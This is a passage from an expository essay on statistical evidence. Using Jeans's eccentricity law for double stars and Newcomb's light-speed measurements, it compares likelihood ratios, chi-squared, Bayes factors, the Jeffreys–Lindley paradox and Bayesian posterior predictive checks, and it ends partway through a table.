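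Royall gave the ratio a scale by imagining an urn that holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black. If we draw balls with replacement, each white ball is twice as probable if the urn is all white, so three in a row give a ratio of 8. Royall called this fairly strong evidence that the urn is all white. Five in a row give 32, which he called strong evidence.

A likelihood ratio needs two models, so on this view data can't support or undermine a simple model on its own. Goodman (1993), in *p Values, Hypothesis Tests, and Likelihood*, defines statistical evidence as the relative support that data give to two hypotheses. By this definition the p-value doesn't measure evidence, because it involves only one hypothesis and depends partly on results nobody observed.

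Likelihoodists accept this because they see no way to judge a probability by itself, such as the 0.0001 that Jeans's law gives the 83 double stars. The likelihoodist Royall distinguished three questions: how to interpret data as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. He offered the law of likelihood as an answer only to the first.

### The double stars and their rivals

The simplest rival to Jeans's law is that eccentricities are evenly spread. Among stars with e below 0.6, a third would then fall in the band from 0 to 0.2 and a sixth in each of the four narrower bands. A star in the top band is 11/6 times as probable under Jeans's law as under the even spread, while a star in the lowest band is only 1/3 as probable. If the orbits are independent, we can multiply the ratios for all 83 stars:

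$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{11}\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{9}\left(\tfrac{7}{6}\right)^{14}\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{24}\left(\tfrac{11}{6}\right)^{25} \approx 607{,}000$$

The data favour Jeans's law by about 600,000 to 1, which is about as strong as the evidence from drawing 19 white balls in a row from Royall's urn. The same counts give very different ratios against other rivals.

| Rival model for the 83 stars | Likelihood of Jeans's law divided by that of the rival |
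|---|---|
| Eccentricities evenly spread | 607,000 |
| Power law with exponent 1.5 | 12 |
| Power law with exponent 2.5 | 8 |
| Any model that also predicts the e² law | 1 |
| The shares that fit the counts best | 0.43 |
| The counts had to be 11, 9, 14, 24 and 25 | 0.0001 |

Likelihoods let us rank the power laws that a chi-squared test would only fail to reject. No exponent has a likelihood more than half of one per cent higher than that of Jeans's exponent, 2.

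The ratio of 600,000 depends on Jeans's cut. On all 116 orbits, the data favour the even spread over Jeans's law by about 1.2 million to 1, mainly because 72% of the orbits have e below 0.6, where Jeans's law predicts 36% and the even spread predicts 60%. Other catalogues mostly agree with the full list, and Geller and colleagues note that even the sample Jeans first used, in 1919, did not follow his law.

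Which of the two ratios is right depends on how many elongated orbits astronomers miss. The law of likelihood properly applies to models that give probabilities to the catalogue, not to the binaries in the sky, so each model must include an assumption about what astronomers fail to record. If they record orbits equally well up to an eccentricity of 0.6 and miss an unknown share beyond it, only the 83 stars are informative about the law the orbits follow, and the ratio of 600,000 stands. If they miss none, the ratio is 1.2 million in the other direction.

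### Why the eccentricities could not date the stars

Jeans wanted evidence for the long time scale, not just for the e² law. His inference would have been sound if young binaries had to have evenly spread eccentricities, because the 83 orbits would then favour the long time scale by 600,000 to 1. But an astronomer who believes in the short time scale can predict the same law from Ambartsumian's assumption that the density of binaries depends on energy alone. The likelihood ratio between the time scales is then 1.

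Pavlík (2026), in *The geometric origin of the thermal eccentricity law*, shows how little the law requires. Among orbits of one energy, the number of possible states with angular momentum J is proportional to J, because a star can move sideways to the line joining the pair in two independent directions. In a space of D dimensions there would be D − 1 such directions, and the density of eccentricities would be

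$$f_D(e) = (D-1)\,e\,(1-e^2)^{(D-3)/2}$$

With D = 3 this is 2e, which is Jeans's law. Pavlík also illustrates the result geometrically. If we pick two points at random on a sphere of radius 1 and halve the straight-line distance between them, the half-distances follow the same law, even though the points have no age.

To tell the time scales apart, astronomers needed data that were more probable on one than on the other. Binary stars provided such data. In *Astronomy and cosmogony*, Jeans had calculated that binaries in the final steady state would show no correlation between period and eccentricity, but in his tables the two increased together markedly. As Antognini recounts, Ambartsumian pointed out that binaries break up over time, so the large number that survive is strong evidence against equipartition. Öpik (1956) concluded from the distances between the stars in wide pairs that equipartition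 could not have taken place, and that passing stars could not have been disturbing these pairs for more than about 5 billion years.

### Chi-squared as a likelihood ratio

Likelihood also explains what chi-squared measures. Of all the models that assign fixed shares to the five bands, the one that makes the counts most probable uses the shares actually observed. Its likelihood divided by that of Jeans's law is the product of (O/E)^O over the bands, and twice the natural logarithm of that product is a discrepancy measure called G:

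$$G = 2\sum O \ln\frac{O}{E}$$

For the double stars G is 1.71, so the ratio is e^0.854, or 2.35.

Pearson's chi-squared is an approximation to G. Let d be the difference O − E in a band. When d is small compared with E, O ln(O/E) is close to d + d²/2E. The values of d add up to zero, because the observed and expected counts have the same total, so only the second term matters:

$$G \approx \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

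Pearson named no rival when he devised his test, but anyone who calculates chi-squared is roughly comparing the model with the best-fitting shares.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes preferred the exact version. In chapter 9 of *Probability Theory* (2003), he expressed it in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). For the double stars, the value is 3.7 decibels.

Jaynes used a thick coin to show how misleading the approximation can be. In 29 tosses, the coin lands heads 14 times, tails 14 times and on its edge once. Someone who knows coins gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, while someone who has never seen a coin gives each a probability of 1/3. Chi-squared is 15.3 for the first model and 11.7 for the second, so the second appears to fit better. But the scores in decibels are 8.3 and 35.2, so the data are nearly 500 times as probable under the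 first model. Almost all of the first model's chi-squared comes from the one edge landing, because the model predicted only 0.058 of them and the formula divides by that number.

### The limit a good fit sets

The best-fitting shares are the strongest possible rival of their kind, so a good fit limits how far the data can favour any other rival of that kind. If a theory treats the orbits as independent and gives every orbit the same set of probabilities for the five bands, the 83 stars can't favour it over Jeans's law by more than 2.35 to 1, whatever those probabilities are. This is weaker evidence than two white balls from Royall's urn.

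So a good fit does count somewhat in a model's favour, even if no rival has been specified. But the limit depends on the number of cells as well as on P.

| Degrees of freedom | Limit when P is 0.5 | Limit when P is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 5.4 to 1 | 115 to 1 |
| 8 | 39 to 1 | 2,300 to 1 |
| 20 | 16,000 to 1 | 6.6 million to 1 |

With 20 degrees of freedom, a model can have an ordinary P of 0.5 while the data favour some rival by as much as 16,000 to 1. The good fit therefore rules out very little. Such a high ratio doesn't make the model doubtful, because a rival with 20 adjustable quantities will fit much of the chance variation even when the model is true. A rival that someone proposes for independent reasons could be far below the 16,000 to 1 limit or close to it, and we have to calculate its likelihood to find out.

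Goodman argues that when a model fits badly, P substantially overstates the evidence against it. The first row of the table supports him. When only one quantity is free to vary, a P of 0.05 means the data favour the best possible alternative by at most 6.8 to 1, which is less than the ratio Royall called fairly strong evidence.

The limit does not apply to models of a different kind. If binaries born in the same cluster tend to have similar eccentricities, the orbits are not independent, and a model that allows for this could beat Jeans's law by more than 2.35 to 1. A model of how eccentricities vary within each band could also do so if we used the individual measurements instead of the five counts.

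### The made-to-measure rival

The most extreme rival of a different kind is the last model in the double-star table. Its likelihood is more than 9,000 times that of Jeans's law because it was built to fit the data. The statistician George Barnard pointed out in his 1972 review of Hacking's book that such a rival is always available.

A version of the problem arises in arguments about evolution. Robert (2010), in a review of Elliott Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution*, notes that a god can explain any observed fact with the highest likelihood, but can't be used to predict a fact that nobody has observed.

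In reply, Royall accepted the result but denied that it does any harm. Suppose we shuffle an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turn over the ace of diamonds. This is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the pack is normal. Royall thought the card does favour the trick pack by 52 to 1, but that this is no reason to believe in the trick pack, because it was very improbable to begin with.

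We can take his reply further. Before we turned over the card, we had no more reason to suspect a pack made up entirely of aces of diamonds than one made up of any other single card. Drawing the ace multiplies the odds on the ace pack against a normal pack by 52, but it also rules out the other 51 trick packs, so the probability that the pack is a trick pack has not changed. Similarly, there are about 2.2 million made-to-measure models for the double stars, one for each way to divide 83 stars among five bands, and the counts rule out all but one of them.

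This seems right, but it relies on how probable the models were before anyone saw the data, and likelihoodists wanted a measure of evidence that does not need such probabilities. They can reply that the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on these probabilities, but then we can't judge from the ratio alone whether to take a rival model seriously.

We can also reply by asking what the rival predicts next. The model on which the counts had to be 11, 9, 14, 24 and 25 gives no probabilities for the 84th star. We could extend it by assuming that new orbits will fall in the bands in the same shares, but it then becomes an ordinary model with the best-fitting shares, and its likelihood ratio over Jeans's law drops from more than 9,000 to 2.35. If Jeans's law is true, we should expect another 83 orbits to favour it over those shares by about 2.4 to 1, which would cancel the rival's lead.

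A critic might want to ban rivals invented after the data came in. If the tester names one rival beforehand, the chance that the likelihood ratio will favor it over a true model by 20 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 20, as in Shafer's bets. This bound doesn't hold if the tester can pick the rival afterwards. But a strict likelihoodist can't make the ban part of the theory of evidence, because the two likelihoods are the same no matter when someone thought of the rival. Mayo regards this as a fatal defect in the law of likelihood. In her view, the strength of the evidence depends on how easily the method would have turned up a well-fitting rival by chance.

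### Hypotheses with free parameters

The law of likelihood is clearest when both hypotheses are simple. In a passage that Goodman quotes, Fisher explained the difficulty with composite ones by comparing the likelihood of one hypothesis or another to the income of one of two men, which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant. For example, the hypothesis that eccentricities follow some power law has no single likelihood, because the counts are 12 times more probable with an exponent of 2 than with 1.5.

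The hypothesis that Jeans's law is false has no likelihood either, because it covers every other distribution. The data therefore can't favour Jeans's law over its negation, although that is what many people mean by evidence that a law is true.

One way to deal with free parameters is to report only the likelihood of each value. Exponents from about 1.54 to 2.5 have likelihoods within a factor of 8 of the best one, so the 83 orbits are not fairly strong evidence against any of them compared with the best. This is more informative than a P of 0.79, but it does not assess power laws as a family.

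We could instead score a family by the likelihood of its best-fitting member, as G does with the shares of the five bands. But then no member can ever score higher than its family. Robert objects that a likelihood ratio between a model and a special case of it is meaningless without a correction for the number of free parameters.

Sober's preferred correction is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how accurately a model fitted to old data will predict new data. To apply it, we divide a model's highest likelihood by e, about 2.72, once for each free parameter. The model with the best-fitting shares has four free parameters, so we divide its likelihood by about 55. This changes the ratio from 2.35 to 1 in its favor to about 23 to 1 in favor of Jeans's law.

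After this correction, a good fit can count in favour of a simple model and against the broader family that contains it. But the figure of 23 is an estimate about future predictions, not a ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, so it does not follow from the law of likelihood. Robert prefers the Bayesian solution, which averages each model's likelihood over its parameters.

### Judging a model by itself

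Scientists often seem to judge a model without comparing it with another. On the full catalogue, the likelihood ratio favours the even spread over Jeans's law by 1.2 million to 1, but the even spread also fits very badly. Its chi-squared is about 43 on 8 degrees of freedom, which gives a P of about one in a million. The likelihood ratio between these two models does not reveal this poor fit.

Likelihoodists reply that this judgement is also a comparison. Inman notes that Edwards and Jeffreys both criticised Fisher and Pearson for stating only one hypothesis in their tests, and Sober writes that "to test a theory, you need to test it against alternatives". Here the alternative is the set of shares that best fits the 116 orbits, and the data favour it over the even spread by about 230 million to 1. A gap this large makes it reasonable to expect that some sensible model, even if nobody has thought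 of it yet, would also do far better than the even spread, as happened with Beall's insect counts.

But the best-fitting shares almost always have a higher likelihood than the model, so we need to know how large a likelihood ratio is too large. A ratio of 230 million is alarming because a true model with 8 degrees of freedom produces a ratio above 2,300 only about 5% of the time. That 5% is a tail area, and likelihoodists reject tail areas as measures of evidence.

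For a related reason, Robert doubts that likelihoodists form a separate school. He argues that calibrating a likelihood outside a Bayesian analysis leads either to a Neyman–Pearson test or to a predictive tool like Akaike's. Someone who uses none of these methods can still rank the even spread above Jeans's law, but can't say that both models are bad without a better one to compare them with.

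## Bayes factors: how a stated alternative lets data support a model

Likelihoodists cannot assign a single likelihood to the hypothesis that eccentricities follow some power law, because each exponent gives the data a different probability. Bayesians solve this by averaging the likelihoods, weighting each exponent by how plausible it would be if the hypothesis were true. These weights form a probability distribution called a prior. Bayes' theorem can then be applied to a composite model just as it is to a simple one, and a good fit can count as evidence for the model.

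### From odds to averages

By Bayes' theorem, data x multiply the odds on M₁ against M₂ by the ratio Pr(x | M₁)/Pr(x | M₂). If a model has a free parameter θ with prior π(θ), the rules of probability give

$$\Pr(x \mid M) = \int \Pr(x \mid \theta, M)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two such quantities. When both models are simple, there is nothing to average, so the Bayes factor is an ordinary likelihood ratio.

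Suppose we test a fair coin against a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In 100 tosses, the second model gives every number of heads from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101. The fair coin gives 50 heads a probability of about 0.080, so this result favours the fair coin by 8 to 1.

The second model includes the fair coin as a special case, so its best-fitting member always fits the data at least as well. The Bayes factor still favors the fair coin here because the second model spread most of its probability over results that did not occur, such as 10 or 90 heads. The fair-coin model put more than 99% of its probability between 35 and 65 heads. This was a riskier prediction, since 70 heads would have given a Bayes factor of more than 400 to 1 against the fair coin.

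### The Bayes factor for the double stars

The corresponding alternative to Jeans's law lets the shares of the five bands be any five numbers that add up to 1, all equally probable. Every way of dividing 83 stars among five bands then has the same probability:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{87}{4}} = \frac{1}{2{,}225{,}895} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Dividing the law's 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ by this gives a Bayes factor of 233 in favour of the law, the same ratio that Popper's formula used. Someone who thought the two models equally probable beforehand should now give the law a probability of 0.996.

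This factor has two parts. The counts are 2.35 times as probable under the best-fitting shares as under the law. But the average likelihood over all possible shares is about 1/550 of the likelihood under the best-fitting ones, because most sets of shares predict the counts very badly. Dividing 550 by 2.35 gives about 233.

The same method can also give strong evidence against the law. For the full catalogue of 116 orbits, divided into nine bands, the Bayes factor favours the flat alternative by about 2 billion to 1.

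But the factor of 233 depends on the alternative. We can also centre the alternative on the law and let the shares vary only a little, or consider only power laws like Jeans's.

| Alternative to Jeans's law | Bayes factor for the law |
|---|---|
| Any shares, all equally probable | 233 |
| Shares near the law's, top band typically within 8 percentage points | 6.2 |
| The same, within 2.4 points | 1.3 |
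| The same, within 0.8 points | 1.03 |
| Power laws, exponent anywhere from 0 to 100 | 170 |
| Power laws, exponent from 0 to 10 | 17 |
| Power laws, exponent from 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.8 |

The factor falls towards 1 as the alternative gets closer to the law, because the two then predict almost the same counts and 83 orbits are too few to distinguish them. The factor rises without limit as we add exponents to the alternative that no astronomer would consider. An exponent of 50 would put practically every orbit in the top band, so ruling it out is not meaningful support for Jeans's law. An astronomer who already expected something like a power law should therefore give more weight to the lower figures than to the 233.

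### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

A Bayes factor can favor a model over a wide alternative even when the model fits the data badly. Harold Jeffreys noticed this in the 1930s, and the statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957. In the table, P stays at about 0.05 for the hypothesis that a coin is fair, and the Bayes factor compares that hypothesis with the flat alternative.

| Tosses | Heads | Bayes factor for the fair coin |
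|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,098 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,980 | 117 |

A test at the 0.05 level treats the three results almost alike, but the last one favours the fair coin by more than 100 to 1. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) gives similar figures for the mean of normal measurements. If the tested value and its alternative are equally probable at the start and the P value is 0.05, the probability of the tested value is 0.37 after 10 measurements, 0.60 after 100 and 0.82 after 1,000.

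The reason is that a fixed P corresponds to a smaller departure from the model as the sample grows. In a million tosses, 500,980 heads is a share of 50.098%. That result is only 6.8 times as probable with a coin of exactly that bias as with a fair coin, and the ratio is the same at every sample size when P is 0.05. The flat alternative includes this coin, but gives almost all its weight to coins that a million tosses rule out.

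The result changes with the alternative. If the alternative is instead that the chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0.498 and 0.502, the same million tosses favor it over the fair coin by about 2 to 1. The Bayes factor of 117 is good evidence that the coin is not badly biased, but it does not show that the coin is exactly fair.

Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, similarly traces the conflict to using a sharp hypothesis in place of a small range of acceptable values. According to Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, this substitution is safe if the range extends no more than a quarter of a standard error either side of the exact value. For a coin, that is 1.25 percentage points in 100 tosses but only 0.0125 points in a million. A casino that regards a coin with a 50.1% chance of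 heads as fair can therefore test exact fairness with 100 tosses, but with a million it should test the range instead.

Others blame the Bayesian method. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) treats Bayesian reasoning as an analogy that is useful under some conditions but stretched too far in Lindley's case. The statistician I. J. Good preferred to adjust P. For a fixed P, the evidence against an exact hypothesis is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so he proposed multiplying P by √(n/100) and capping the result at 0.5. A P of 0.05 from 10,000 tosses then becomes 0.5.

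### Can the choice of alternative reverse the verdict?

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, shows that the problem does not require an enormous sample. The setting is again a normal mean, with a prior under the alternative that is normal, centred on the tested value, with standard deviation τ. Measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and z is the distance of the sample mean from the tested value in standard errors. With n measurements, and writing w for 1 + nτ², the Bayes factor for the tested value is

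$$B = \sqrt{w}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}z^2\left(1-\frac{1}{w}\right)}$$

The square root raises B as the alternative gets wider, and the exponential lowers B when the alternative explains the departure from the model. If z is greater than 1, B falls below 1 as τ increases from zero, then rises above 1 as τ increases further, so any such result can count for or against the model, depending on τ. With 5,000 measurements and a P of 0.05, B is 0.62 when τ is 0.05 and 20.7 when τ is 2.

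Lovric concludes that Bayes factors are less suitable as default measures of evidence than their supporters claim. The objection is strong against reporting a single factor from a software package's default prior, but weaker against Bayes factors in general. In another of the paper's examples, with 50 measurements, two reasonable priors give Bayes factors of 0.83 and 1.47. These are on opposite sides of 1, but both are weaker evidence than one white ball from Royall's urn. When z is 3, again with 50 measurements, changing which hypothesis the factor favors would require a prior with a standard deviation of 12.7, far wider than most scientists could defend.

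The conclusion is more stable when the fit is good. If z is at most 1, the formula gives a factor above 1 for every value of τ. Berger and Sellke prove more generally that such a result favours the tested value over any alternative that treats departures in the two directions alike. With one degree of freedom, z is below 1 whenever P is above 0.32.

A similar result holds for chi-squared in large samples. Suppose the alternative spreads its departures from the model evenly in every direction, on the scale that chi-squared uses. Then the data favour the model whenever chi-squared is less than its degrees of freedom. The double stars have a chi-squared of 1.69 on 4 degrees of freedom, so they favour Jeans's law over every alternative of this kind.

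A good fit therefore supports a model against an even-handed alternative, even if nobody has settled how wide that alternative should be. P alone does not determine the strength of that support, which could be 1.03 to 1 or 233 to 1. The data can still favor an alternative that happens to predict a departure in the right direction, and they favor the best-fitting shares over the model by 2.35 to 1.

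### What a small P is worth

Berger and Sellke wanted to know how strongly a P of 0.05 can count against an exact hypothesis. They gave the hypothesis and its alternative equal prior probabilities, then searched for the alternative that made the hypothesis least probable given the data.

| Alternatives allowed | Lowest probability of the hypothesis when P is 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Any at all | 0.13 |
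| Any symmetric about the tested value | 0.23 |
| Symmetric, with larger departures never more probable than smaller ones | 0.29 |
| Normal, centred on the tested value | 0.32 |

Even the first row, which corresponds to choosing the alternative after seeing the data, gives the hypothesis a probability more than twice 0.05. Someone who reads P as the probability that the hypothesis is true will therefore overstate the evidence against it.

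Sellke and colleagues turned this into a formula that requires only P. A true model spreads P evenly between 0 and 1, but an alternative should make small values more common. The authors describe this with the density ξp^(ξ − 1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller ξ means that small values of P are more common. Setting the derivative with respect to ξ to zero gives ξ = −1/ln p as the alternative that makes the observed P most probable. The Bayes factor for the model against that alternative is

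$$B_{\min} = -e\,p\ln p$$

At P = 0.05 the bound is 0.41, so the evidence against the model is at most about 2.5 to 1. At P = 0.01 it is 0.125, or 8 to 1. The formula also holds for a wider class of alternatives, roughly those that increasingly concentrate P near zero. The authors recommend it particularly for testing fit when no explicit alternative is available.

The formula is of little help when the fit is good. When P exceeds 1/e, about 0.37, the best ξ would be greater than 1, which would make large values of P more common than they are under the model. The class excludes such alternatives, so the closest competitor is the model itself and the bound stays at 1. We learn only that no alternative in the class does better than the model. For the double stars, P is 0.79 and the bound is 1, but the Bayes factor for the law depends on the alternative. It is 1.8 against an alternative that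 the test would detect 22% of the time at the 0.05 level, and 8 against one that it would detect 74% of the time.

The formula also does not limit every Bayes factor against a model, because it uses only P and the full data may be more informative. If we extend Jeans's cut to 0.7, P is 0.0012 and the formula allows at most about 45 to 1 against the law. But the Bayes factor on the six bands is about 110 to 1 in favor of the flat alternative over the law. The law predicts nearly 24 stars in the last band, which contains six, and chi-squared understates how improbable that is.

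### The reply of Casella and Roger Berger

James Berger and Sellke's paper appeared alongside Casella and Roger Berger's *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*. Casella and Roger Berger were more favourable to P values. They argued that few experimenters want to know whether a difference is exactly zero. Experimenters usually want to know whether a new treatment is better than the old one, so the hypothesis to test is that the effect is zero or negative.

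When we ask whether an effect is positive or not, neither hypothesis is a single point, and we can treat the two sides identically. Casella and Berger considered priors that are symmetric about zero and never give a larger effect more weight than a smaller one. For normal measurements, and others of a similar form, the lowest probability of "zero or negative" after seeing the data, across all these priors, equals P. So a P of 0.05 can correspond to a probability of 0.05, and P no longer exaggerates the evidence against "zero or negative".

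They blamed the disagreement on the other paper's practice of giving half the prior probability to a single point. If a treatment appears to help, zero fits the data better than any negative effect does. Putting all the prior probability for the hypothesis of no benefit at zero therefore favours that hypothesis as much as possible. In their rejoinder they advised, for most problems of this kind, "Set up the confidence interval and be done with it!"

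James Berger and Sellke replied that exact hypotheses are often the right ones to test. A researcher who hopes to show that vitamin C helps against colds has to take seriously the possibility that it does essentially nothing. They also thought the rival result weakened the case for P values, because the same P value would mean different things for different hypotheses.

The second pair's objection seems weaker for tests of fit than for clinical trials. Jeans's law already specifies every share; he did not start with a vague claim and then concentrate its probability on a convenient point. Also, "greater than" and "less than" have no obvious meaning when five shares can vary at once. The objection still applies to giving the law a prior probability of one half. Karl Pearson, who expected every curve to fail given enough observations, would have given it a prior probability of zero. But he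 could still have calculated the Bayes factor, which does not depend on that probability.

### Why support grows more slowly than refutation

If a coin lands heads in exactly 500 of 1,000 tosses, the Bayes factor for the fair coin against the flat alternative is about 25 to 1. If it lands heads 600 times, the factor is about 22 million to 1 against the fair coin. The largest possible factor for the fair coin grows only as the square root of the number of tosses, while the factor against it grows exponentially if the coin is biased.

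This happens because the flat alternative includes coins very close to fair, which predict half heads almost as well as the fair coin does. Only a larger sample can rule them out. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, therefore prefer priors that give almost no weight to tiny departures from the model. With these priors, the support for a true model grows roughly as the exponential of the square root of the sample size, but the test no longer covers small departures.

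They plot the Bayes factor against the size of the departure it assumes, instead of choosing one alternative. For a chi-squared test they calculate it from the statistic alone, as Berger and Sellke had suggested for tests of fit. In an example with six cells, chi-squared is 4.35 on 5 degrees of freedom, so P is 0.5. The data then favour the model by more than 100 to 1 over alternatives centred on typical departures of more than 19% from the predicted cell probabilities. When chi-squared is 15.1 and P is 0.01, the data strongly favour alternatives centred between 10% and 14% over the model. These limits depend on the sample size. Readers can look up the departure that matters to them on the plot, so it seems a better report of a good fit than any single number.

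Support can grow quickly when the alternative is a definite rival that does not contain the model. *Bayes Risk for Goodness of Fit Tests* (2026) compares the normal distribution with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. Both have two free parameters, so neither gets a growing penalty for flexibility, and the logarithm of the Bayes factor for Laplace is approximately

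$$n\left[\ln\frac{\hat\sigma}{\hat b} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the sample and b̂ is the average distance from its median. (The paper's formula omits ln 2, an error that would make it favour the Laplace even on normal data.) For normal data the bracket is about −0.048, so 100 observations typically favour the normal by about 130 to 1. For Laplace data it is about 0.072, so 100 observations typically favour the Laplace by about 1,400 to 1. A test of normality alone could only fail to reject the normal for the normal data, whereas this comparison strongly supports it over a stated alternative, the Laplace.

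### Alternatives to a whole curve

Often a scientist has no particular rival model in mind and wants to test a curve against any other shape. The alternative then needs a prior over curves, which have infinitely many free quantities. Statisticians call such models nonparametric.

Verdinelli and Wasserman, in *Bayesian goodness-of-fit testing using infinite-dimensional exponential families* (1998), distort the curve under test by multiplying it by the exponential of a random function, then rescaling the result so that its total probability is 1. If the random function is flat, the curve is unchanged. They draw the function from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that typically makes values at neighbouring points similar. Requiring the Bayes factor to find the right answer in large samples restricts the choice of process. One adjustable quantity remains, and they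 suggest a default for it based on simulations.

Berger and Guglielmi (2001), in *Bayesian and Conditional Frequentist Testing of a Parametric Model Versus Nonparametric Alternatives*, build the alternative with a Pólya tree. In the simplest version, we cut the range of the data at the point where the model puts half its probability on each side. The alternative lets the true share of probability on the left vary randomly around one half. We then cut each side in the same way, and continue until the pieces are as small as we like. Letting the shares vary less at each successive stage keeps the curves from becoming too jagged.

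The details of the alternative can decide the result for reasons unrelated to how well the model fits. For example, the Dirichlet process, a popular prior, produces only discrete distributions, under which exact values should often repeat. If someone uses it directly as the alternative for continuous measurements, the lack of repeats counts against it, whatever the shape of the data.

Even with a suitable construction, the analyst must decide how large and how smooth the distortions should be. Large distortions make the alternative easy to beat, as exponents up to 100 did for Jeans's law, while very small ones bring the Bayes factor close to 1. The analyst must say which kinds of curve are plausible, but no longer has to name a rival curve.

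### The probability of "some other model"

A nonparametric alternative is still a model with a stated prior. To calculate the probability of Jeans's law itself, rather than compare it with stated alternatives, a Bayesian must also consider everything nobody has thought of, a hypothesis philosophers call the catch-all. Its likelihood would be an average over all other models, weighted by their plausibility, but nobody can list the models or supply the weights. Robert and Rousseau describe the statistical form of this difficulty. The alternative in a test of fit includes every other distribution, and there is no obvious standard prior for so large a collection.

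Suppose an astronomer gives Jeans's law a probability of 0.45, evenly spread eccentricities 0.45, and "something else" 0.1. The 83 orbits favour the law over the even spread by about 600,000 to 1, so the probability of the even spread falls almost to zero. The law's final probability then depends on how probable the counts are under "something else".

| What "something else" covers | Probability of Jeans's law after seeing the counts |
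|---|---|
| The flat alternative, with all shares equally probable | 0.999 |
| The shares that fit the counts best | 0.66 |
| A model on which exactly these counts had to occur | less than 0.001 |

If the astronomer assumes that the orbits are independent and that each has the same probabilities for the five bands, the second row is the worst case, because no model of that kind can fit better. The good fit then raises the law's probability from 0.45 to at least 0.66, whatever the unknown theory is.

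Without that assumption, there is no such guarantee. The third row is absurd as an advance prediction, but less extreme possibilities are not. Astronomers might have selected orbits in a way nobody suspected, or binaries born together might have related eccentricities. To rule out a large fall in the law's probability, the astronomer would have to judge that such explanations, taken together, were unlikely to predict these counts much better than the law. The Bayes factor of 233 is no basis for that judgement, because it compares the law only with the flat alternative.

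## Bayesian model checking: rejecting a model with no rival in hand

A Bayesian cannot calculate the probability of Jeans's law without saying how probable the data are under "some other model". One response is that a model can be rejected only in favor of a stated competitor, so a bad fit alone refutes nothing. Gelman, in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, calls this view common and blames it for discouraging Bayesians from checking whether their models fit. Gelman is among the Bayesians who instead use Bayes' theorem to estimate quantities within a model and then test the whole model against the data, much as Pearson did.

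### Estimation and criticism

The British statistician George Box set out the second approach in 1980. A Bayesian model consists of a prior for the parameters θ and a probability for the data y given those parameters. Together they give a joint probability, which we can split into two factors:

$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\; p(y)$$

The first factor is the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. Box used it for estimation, which assumes the model is correct. The second is the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible data set before any data are observed. Box used it for criticism. If the observed data are very improbable compared with other data the model could have produced, something in the model is probably wrong.

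For example, suppose an instrument has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a physicist's prior for the quantity it measures is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The instrument reads 50. The model would produce a reading that high only about 3 times in 10 million, so Box's check casts serious doubt on the model. The posterior doesn't reveal the problem, because it is a narrow curve centred on 49.5 that looks like the result of a successful measurement.

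Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, follow Box and describe model checking as broadly Popperian falsification. They work mainly in social science, where they think every model in use is false and enough data would reject any of them. They therefore see little point in calculating the probability that a model is true. Instead, they use the posterior to work out what a model implies, then compare those implications with the data. The prior is one of the assumptions under test and need not express anyone's beliefs.

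### Newcomb's 66 measurements

Their main tool is the posterior predictive check, which compares the data with new data simulated from the fitted model. A standard example uses the astronomer Simon Newcomb's 1882 measurements of the time light takes to travel about 7.4 kilometres. Statisticians record his 66 times as deviations from 24,800 nanoseconds, so a value of 28 means 24,828. Sixty-four values lie between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44.

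Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. We first fit it using a prior that carries little information about either. The posterior for the mean centres on 26.2, and the standard deviation is probably close to 10.7. A computer then draws one mean and one standard deviation from the posterior, simulates 66 measurements with them, and repeats both steps thousands of times. Each simulated set is called a replication.

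Next we choose a feature of the data to compare. *Illustration of posterior predictive checking* (2007) uses the smallest measurement, because −44 looks like an outlier. The P-value is the proportion of replications in which the smallest value is at or below −44. In a typical replication the smallest value is near zero, and only about one in two million reaches −44. We can reject the normal model without having another to replace it, and we also know that it fails to account for the smallest measurement.

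We chose the feature after seeing the data, which usually exaggerates a misfit. That hardly matters here, because even if a thousand other features would have seemed just as natural to check, allowing for all of them would only raise the P-value to about 1 in 2,000.

According to *Newcomb, self-educated polymath, and his data*, Newcomb left out the most extreme measurement but kept the other suspicious one, −2. The normal model still fits poorly when we refit it to the remaining 65 values, since only about one replication in 1,800 has a value that low. If we drop both measurements, the smallest value is 16, and about half the replications have a value that low.

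The result also depends on which feature of the data we check. We could measure lopsidedness by comparing how far the sixth-highest and sixth-lowest values lie from the mean. About a fifth of replications are at least as lopsided in the observed direction as Newcomb's full data, so the model passes this check even though the data include the −44.

### Using the data twice

The normal model would pass some checks whatever Newcomb had measured. If we test the average, P is exactly 0.5 for any data, because the replications centre on the average that we used to fit the model. The same is true of the standard deviation. We use the same data to fit the model and to test it, so the fitted model already matches the feature we are testing.

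This affects most features only in part. Suppose we check whether the double stars follow some power law, with a flat prior on the exponent, and compute chi-squared at each exponent the posterior allows. In large samples, this check is related to the ordinary chi-squared test on 3 degrees of freedom as follows.

| P from the chi-squared test | P from the posterior predictive check |
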